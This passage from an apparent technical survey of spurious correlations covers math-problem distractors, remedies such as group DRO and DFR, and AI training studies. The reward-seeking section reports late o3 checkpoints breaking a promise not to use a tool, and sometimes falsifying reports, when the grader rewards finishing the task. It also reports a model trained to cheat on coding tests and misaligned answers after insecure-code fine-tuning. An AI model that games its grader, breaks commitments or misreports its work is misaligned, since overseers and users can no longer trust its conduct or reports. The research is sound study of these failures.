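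Within days, a blog post called *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) objected to the kiwi problem. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described the conventions that let people infer more than a speaker literally says. The post argues that if a reasonable person asks the question, the listener may infer that small kiwis do not count, since otherwise the speaker had no reason to mention them. The word "but" makes this reading more natural.

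Other clauses can't reasonably be read as changing the answer. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and requires working out how much Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices. The average fall in accuracy therefore probably includes both reasonable readings and plain mistakes, and the average alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

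*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, tried to separate the two. The original no-op problems were never released, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones in the same style. Without filtering, the added clauses lowered accuracy about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117 problems. It rejected, for instance, a note that the same item had been on sale for €12 the month before. On the remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

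GPT-4o is the most informative of the three because it was also in the original study. Its performance also barely dropped on the filtered problems, so better models cannot fully explain the difference. Much of the original effect seems to have come from ambiguous clauses.

The replication could have missed a small effect, because with 117 problems and an accuracy near 95%, its margin of error is about 4 points. A language model also did the filtering, so it may have favoured clauses that language models easily ignore. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the two judges agreed only modestly. However, accuracy did not fall significantly on the larger selection either.

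### Where distraction persists in newer models

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and training rewards them for correct answers, so they might have more chances to identify unnecessary details. *DAGGER* (2026) tested this on Bangla arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added. Accuracy fell by up to 40.7 percentage points for ordinary models and by 14.2 to 19.9 points for reasoning models, which also produced about five times as much text per problem.

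The most harmful distractors in *DAGGER* gave quantities for other people or objects related to the one in the question. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20% on problems for grades 6 to 8. Some of these details may be ambiguous in the same way as the small kiwis. The language probably matters too, because models are trained on much less Bangla than English.

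A cleaner way to avoid ambiguity is to generate each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. Any quantity that the answer does not depend on is then irrelevant by construction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built problems this way in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* and found that distractors still led models to choose wrong steps and make arithmetic errors. Ambiguous wording therefore does not explain every case of distraction.

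*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Attention sets how strongly each earlier piece of text affects the next one in a language model. The model gave far more attention to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the distractors causing the errors, but attention is weak evidence for the same reason that a high probe score is. A model may attend to a sentence while ruling it out, or harder problems may cause both the extra attention and the errors. Deleting the distractor and rerunning the problem would be a more direct test.

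These results suggest that large models now largely ignore a single, clearly irrelevant clause in a school problem written in English. Models are less reliable when they are small, when the language is less common, or when the irrelevant text closely resembles the relevant facts.

### Testing checkpoints during pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The open model families Pythia and OLMo include public checkpoints from throughout this stage, so anyone can give each checkpoint the same pairs of prompts and see when a distractor starts or stops affecting the model's output.

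Accuracy is a poor measure of how sensitivity to distractors changes during training, because an early checkpoint that fails nearly every clean problem has little accuracy to lose and could appear to ignore them. The same problem affects comparisons between models. In the no-op results, Gemma 2B's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points and GPT-4o's by 31.8, but Gemma 2B lost a larger share of its correct answers (43%). Measuring how far the distractor lowers the probability of the correct answer avoids this problem, because that probability can change even when the model answers incorrectly both with and without the distractor.

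Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, can make models less distracted by irrelevant text. Yang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on problems with strong distractors, and the models improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. But fine-tuning can also make a model rely on a new spurious feature.

### Finding a spurious factor in a fine-tuning update

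A model may learn more than the intended task from a fine-tuning dataset if all the examples share some other property. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an experiment by Betley and co-authors (2025), in which fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the same flawed code came with an educational framing.

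That comparison is a paired test on the training data, since it changes the framing but not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues infer that the model had learned both to write insecure code and to answer like a malicious person. The malicious manner is a spurious factor because it is correlated with the task only in this dataset.

The method estimates a spurious factor from the weights, without anyone having to name the factor first. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and adds a simple correction $\Delta W$ to each chosen weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each of which maps one input direction $v$ to one output direction $u$. The method takes the strongest pattern in $\Delta W$ as its estimate of the spurious factor.

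To explain when this should work, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the push that training example $i$ gives to the weights as

$$g_i = \alpha_i\,u_S v_S^\top + \mu_T + \xi_i.$$

The first term comes from the spurious factor, $\mu_T$ is the average push from the task, and $\xi_i$ is the part of the task that varies from example to example. They then make three assumptions:

1. **The factor is coherent.** Every example pushes the weights in the same spurious direction $u_S v_S^\top$, and only the strength $\alpha_i$ varies.
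2. **The task is complex.** Its average push spreads about evenly over $r_T$ different patterns. Insecure code, for example, includes many unrelated kinds of flaw.
3. **The factor is surprising.** Its average push $\bar\alpha$ is much stronger than the task's, because the original model had no reason to expect the factor and the task together.

Under these assumptions, the strongest pattern $(u_1, v_1)$ in $\Delta W$ satisfies

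$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\,|v_1\cdot v_S| \;\ge\; 1-\frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\tau$ limits how much the task's push varies between them. The left side is 1 if the match is perfect. Suppose the dataset is large enough to neglect the last term, and the task's average push is a fifth as strong as the factor's. If the task spreads over 16 patterns, the match is at least 0.9. If it uses only one pattern, the guarantee falls to 0.6. If the task's push is twice as strong as the factor's, even 16 patterns give no guarantee at all.

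The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a useful skill that the original model lacked might also produce a strong, uniform push, and the method would then pick out that skill. Some pattern will always be strongest, even if the data contain no spurious factor. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting that pattern and using knowledge of the task to decide whether it is unwanted. As with constant features, the training data alone are not enough to determine what is irrelevant.

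To test the method, they fine-tuned each model again while blocking any change along the pattern they had found. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, 4.0% of coherent answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, and blocking the pattern reduced this to zero. The model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of the test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, so it had still learned the intended task.

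In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned politically to the right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. When they blocked the pattern, it rose only to 0.397, so the pattern accounted for more than half of the increase. These results are good evidence that the strongest pattern can contain much of a spurious factor. They are weaker evidence about typical datasets, because the researchers chose datasets where they expected the assumptions to hold.

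### Beliefs about the grader during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program or another model, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. What the grader scores highly can act as a spurious feature. Developers want the model to do what they or its users intend, and during training this usually also earns a high score. In those cases, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, just as a network that looks only at borders succeeds as long as every animal has its usual border.

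One could test for this by stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. A model from late in training followed the grader's preference. In other examples, models recognised the conflict as a test and gave the answer they expected an evaluator to want, so their output depended on their guess about the test as well as on the grader's stated preference.

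Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's weights instead of the prompt. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader and another party prefer. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the alternative, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

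Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might infer that users want the same thing and change its style to suit them. Setting the grader against another party removes this explanation. The measure of reliance is the difference between the two copies,

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of outputs in a given style from two copies of the model. The first copy's documents say that the grader prefers that style and the other party prefers the alternative, and the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each term is the log-odds of the style, which keeps differences visible when a share is close to 0% or 100%. A positive value means that the model's outputs follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

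This is a counterfactual test, like repainting a border. It sets one feature, the model's information about who prefers what, to two different values and compares the outputs on the same task. The main difference is that it edits the weights instead of the input, so it may also change other things about the model.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, with no grader involved. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better,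 since that should have affected every pairing.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

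| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The result was similar on a task where the model could falsify a report, and the difference was again small early in training and large late in training. The individual percentages are harder to interpret because the documents also changed the model's behaviour in general. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because all the documents mentioned honesty.

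To check the test, the researchers trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. The test usually identified the right party, though the version trained to please users still tended to side with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

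The evidence about training comes from a single run of one model family. The rise was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer coding exercises. Models did not always recall the documents in complex settings, so a small difference might mean that the model ignores the grader or that it did not recall the information. The honesty experiments compared only two checkpoints, so they cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the results do not show how the released o3 would behave.

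The test also cannot show why a model sides with the grader. The model might treat approval as a goal in itself or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Either would produce the same difference between the two copies.

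## Reducing reliance, and checking that it is gone

Engineers can reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature by changing the training data, the loss, the last layer, the learning rate or the network's internal features. Each remedy depends on an assumption about what training does. Even a remedy that raises worst-group accuracy may leave the network able to use the feature.

### Adding counterexamples

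Counterexamples, such as a cat image with the border usually found on dog images, break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. Enough of them make the spurious feature uninformative, but partial balancing, with fewer counterexamples, helps less. In the earlier calculation, the best strength for a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time was still about 1.10 even when the core feature was very strong. That limit falls to 0.55 if the feature is right 75% of the time, and it reaches zero only at 50%.

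Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, measured how much counterexamples can correct a network that has already learned a shortcut. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint 4×4 patch in the corner of every automobile image. When they then added the patch to test images of other objects, the flip rate was 0.335, compared with 0.012 before the network had seen the patch.

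They then trained the network a little further on a small correction set. About half of the images showed other objects with the patch, labeled correctly, and the rest showed automobiles without the patch. They trained a control network on the same images and labels, but without any patches.

| Images in correction set | Flip rate with counterexamples | Flip rate with the same images, no patches |
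|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

The control shows that more than a third of the improvement with 50 images came from further training itself and the rest from the patches, whose advantage appeared in all five random seeds. Accuracy on automobiles without the patch also rose, from 48.3% to 80.5%. When the researchers applied the same updates to networks that had never learned the shortcut, no run lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy. But even 200 images left the flip rate at nearly five times its original value, and the researchers knew in advance which patch to correct for.

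Counterexamples can be scarce. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so balancing the four groups by discarding images would leave only 224 of the 4,795 training images. *SAGE* (2026) adds generated images instead. If a feature is easy to edit, engineers can also vary it at random over a wide range, for instance by giving every photograph a random border colour. This works even if the feature is constant in the original data, whereas reweighting cannot help there because no existing example has a different value. As the experiments on augmented data showed, the network may still respond to the feature when its value is outside the training range or the kind of image is different.

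### Weighting groups in the loss

Sagawa and colleagues left the data alone and changed what training minimises. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in the worst group,

$$\max_g \;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land can then influence training as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

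Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. It also fails if the network can fit all the training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero, which leaves nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with an unusually strong weight penalty or early stopping, and raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* extends the method to allow for changes within each group. The extended method outperformed group DRO on two variants of Waterbirds, one with different species in the minority group and one with corrected labels.

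Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found a way to do without group labels in the training set:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network, repeating each collected example many times per epoch and using every other example once.

The method, known as JTT, assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first, so that their early mistakes are mostly on examples where that feature is misleading. If the first network trains for too long, it learns to classify those examples correctly too, leaving few mistakes to collect. On Waterbirds, training the first network for 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

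The early mistakes there included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But about half of the roughly 257 collected images showed waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct class, judging by the rates Liu and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network got these wrong because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Leaving these images out of the collected set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the class imbalance.

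The table gives worst-group accuracy on two image tasks and two text tasks. In MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences are related, and the spurious feature is negation words. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
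| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT still needs some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings using worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, so JTT lost its advantage over ordinary training. The validation set can be small, since 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone still has to know which feature to label.

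### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that networks often learn the core feature even when a spurious one dominates their predictions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* applies this finding in a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). DFR keeps every layer but the last fixed, and refits the last by logistic regression on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. In bird classification, for example, if some of the activations entering that layer describe the bird and others the background, the new weights can favour the bird. Refitting takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models.

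Refitting the last layer works considerably better on held-out examples than on the original training data. One likely reason is that the network has memorised the exceptions in its training set. Its activations would then already separate those exceptions, so the last layer could fit them without relying more on the core feature.

DFR works only if the activations that reach the last layer still contain the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that stacked a digit, the spurious feature, above a second picture, the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, a refitted classifier recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the lower picture alone. When the digit always matched, it still recovered the core feature if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph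 of a car or truck. DFR is therefore least dependable when the core feature is much more complex than the spurious one and the spurious feature always matches the label in training.

Useful information can also be lost before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) refit the classifier on selected activations from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Another option is to train networks to learn more varied features. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) overcame spurious correlations this way in simple settings, but in language modelling, groups of models trained for diversity did no better than groups that differed only in their random seeds.

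### Raising the learning rate

The simplest remedy is to raise the learning rate, which requires no group labels. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* found that doing so, up to the point where training becomes unstable, generally reduced networks' reliance on spurious features.

The proposed explanation assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first, so it is right about most examples and wrong about the exceptions. A high learning rate makes its raw scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its wrong answers. In a batch of 95 ordinary examples and 5 exceptions, if every score has size 1, the exceptions contribute 18% of the total logistic loss. If all the scores grow to size 5, the exceptions contribute 97.5%, and the next update mainly corrects them. At a low learning rate, the scores grow more slowly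 and the exceptions make up less of the loss, so the network can memorise them while it keeps using the spurious feature.

The size of the benefit varied greatly. The supplementary results list each network's lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tried. On balanced test data, a medium-sized image network scored between 68.3% and 91.5% on coloured digits, while a simple fully connected network scored between 72.7% and 76.1%. A larger image network ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% on pairs of digits where the brighter digit was spurious. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%, far below the 88.9% that Liu and colleagues obtained with group DRO, although the two studies used different networks.

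A high learning rate is therefore a useful baseline, but we can't expect it to solve the problem by itself on realistic data. It also affects other remedies. JTT, for example, uses the first network's mistakes to find the exceptions, and a learning rate that stops that network from relying on the shortcut would change which examples it gets wrong.

### Removing internal features

All the remedies so far use examples that break the correlation, either to train the model or to choose settings. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method designed to work without such examples. SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many internal features, with only a few active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

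SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate which internal features most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the last layer on the same training data.

It assumes that the autoencoder represents the unwanted feature separately from the useful ones, and that a person can recognise it.

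Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The test set also included female professors and male nurses. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 influential features in a small language model, Pythia-70M, to be irrelevant, and 43 of 46 in a larger one, Gemma-2-2B. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

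| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The retraining step used the original biased data but didn't bring back the reliance on gender, presumably because little information about gender was left for the last layer to use.

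Later experiments on the Pythia classifier suggest that SHIFT did so well here because most of the gender information came from individual words. Removing only the 10 irrelevant features found directly after the word embeddings, before the model combines words with their context, gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for removing the other 45. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then training a classifier on the model's first layer, gave 89.2% without any sparse autoencoder. SHIFT may still be useful for unwanted features that are not tied to particular words, but this task was too easy to show it.

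### Comparing the remedies

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because the baseline varies widely. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues 73.8%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reported values from 20% to 84% for ordinary training across its settings, and averages from 63% to 95% for the robust methods, after excluding 33 of 200 runs for especially poor results.

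Methods also differ in how they use group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them into those that use group labels in training, such as group DRO, those that use them only for validation examples, such as JTT and DFR, and those that use none. A fair comparison should use the same network, data and training budget for every method, and state which labels each one uses.

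Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, compared several methods on the same architecture with five seeds each. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 11.8% for ordinary training, 30.3% for JTT, 64.0% for group DRO and 81.3% for DFR. Training a new network on group-balanced data gave 50.3%. The low accuracy of ordinary training suggests that this set-up was unusually unfavourable, but DFR's lead is notable because it needs little additional training.

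### Whether the association is gone or only hidden

A classifier can have high worst-group accuracy even if its last layer still uses the spurious feature, as long as the core feature usually outweighs it. Suppose the last layer computes a score of $c + w\,s$, where $c$ is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and $s$ is 1 for a cat's usual border and $-1$ for a dog's. With $w = 0.4$, a cat with a dog's border scores 0.6, so the classifier labels every animal correctly, as it would with $w = 0$. A probe can't distinguish the two cases either, because its readout is trained separately and can recover $s$ from the activations whatever $w$ is. Tripling $s$ does distinguish them, because the cat's score falls to $-0.2$ when $w = 0.4$ but stays at 1 when $w = 0$.

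Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test applies this idea to real networks. Using a set of images with known labels and spurious features, it works as follows:

1. Within each class, find the direction $u$ in the last layer's input that separates the two values of the spurious feature. The test first removes part of the difference between the classes, so that $u$ does not simply encode the label.
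2. Skip any class where the two groups overlap too much along $u$ or contain too few images.
3. For each test image with activations $h$, amplify what remains of the feature:
$$h' = h + \beta\,\big(u\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,u,$$
where $u$ has length 1 and $\mu$ is the average activation for the image's true class. With the default $\beta = 2$, the component along $u$ triples.
4. Give $h'$ to the *original* last layer and count the new errors.

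The CelebA results show why this is worth doing. The method in the last row penalises the network for encoding the spurious feature within each class.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | After amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 13.9% |
| New network, balanced data | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| JTT | 78.5% | 51.7% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 58.9% |
| DFR | 81.7% | 57.2% |
| Penalty on encoding the feature (A-NegGrad+) | 81.8% | 46.1% |

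Before amplification, the five remedies performed almost equally well. Afterwards, only the network trained on balanced data from the start kept most of its accuracy. None of the other remedies had erased the spurious feature, which could be recovered with a linear probe about as well as after ordinary training. The pattern was weaker on dog photographs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, where JTT, group DRO and DFR lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 31 for ordinary training.

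Lu and Ji checked that the errors did not come from disturbing the activations in general. Amplifying random directions lowered worst-group accuracy by at most about 0.2 points on average, and amplifying directions computed from shuffled feature labels lowered it by at most about 1 point. In the audit itself, the average drop across the methods was 16.5 to 32.2 points, depending on the dataset.

But the size of the drop depends on the test's settings. On CelebA it averaged 4.2 points with $\beta = 0.25$ and 32.2 points with $\beta = 2$. Removing all of the difference between classes in step 1, instead of half, reduced the drop to 1.9 points. Amplification can also push activations beyond their usual range, so it resembles a range-shift test inside the network. A large drop shows that the last layer still responds to the feature, but it doesn't show that ordinary images will trigger the errors.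 A small drop doesn't rule out nonlinear reliance or reliance introduced by an earlier layer.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. For DFR on Waterbirds, they imply that worst-group accuracy stayed at 72.1% after amplification while the error rate on birds with mismatched backgrounds reached 55.4%. These can't both be true, because with two classes every error on these birds lowers the accuracy of a mismatched group. The figures for DFR and JTT on the dog photographs conflict in the same way, as do those for the balanced network on CelebA, where an error rate of 25.1% on mismatched images allows a worst-group accuracy of at most 74.9%, not 77.9%. An accuracy of 74.9% would still be the highest in the table after amplification.

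### Exact and learned invariance

No remedy that works through training guarantees that reliance is completely removed. In the patch experiment, for example, a flip rate of 0.101 remained. Some changes to the input or architecture do guarantee complete removal.

The most direct way to remove reliance on a feature is to delete it before the network receives it. An engineer can crop the border off every photograph, or paint every border the same grey, in both training and use. The output then cannot depend on the original border, even if its colour is unlike any in the training data. Setting all of a feature's first-layer weights to zero and keeping them there has the same effect, whereas weight decay only moves them toward zero.

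Deleting a feature guarantees only that it has no direct effect. A biography without pronouns may still reveal a person's gender through a first name or the name of a college. Deleting a feature can also lower accuracy if the model needs it to correct another measurement, as in the earlier example of age and blood pressure.

Some irrelevant properties, such as an image's orientation, have no input of their own to delete. For these, an engineer can build the symmetry into the network. To ignore rotations by 90 degrees, it is enough to average the outputs for all four orientations:

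$$\bar f(x) = \tfrac14\big(f(x)+f(rx)+f(r^2x)+f(r^3x)\big),$$

where $r$ rotates the image by 90 degrees. Rotating $x$ only changes the order of the four terms, so the average stays the same for any image and any weights. By contrast, Lyle and colleagues' networks, which learned from rotated digits, became more sensitive to the rotation of clothing. The price is four times the computation, and the symmetry must really be irrelevant. A network that ignores half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

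Rotating a grid of pixels by other angles requires interpolation and cuts off corners, so the guarantee becomes approximate again. Background, texture and writing style are harder still, because nobody can list all their possible values or change them without affecting anything else. For these, engineers must use training and testing, and repeat the tests after any further training. Fine-tuning cannot make a network rely on a border it never receives, but the networks that Park and colleagues had trained to ignore texture relied on it again after one epoch of training on new data.
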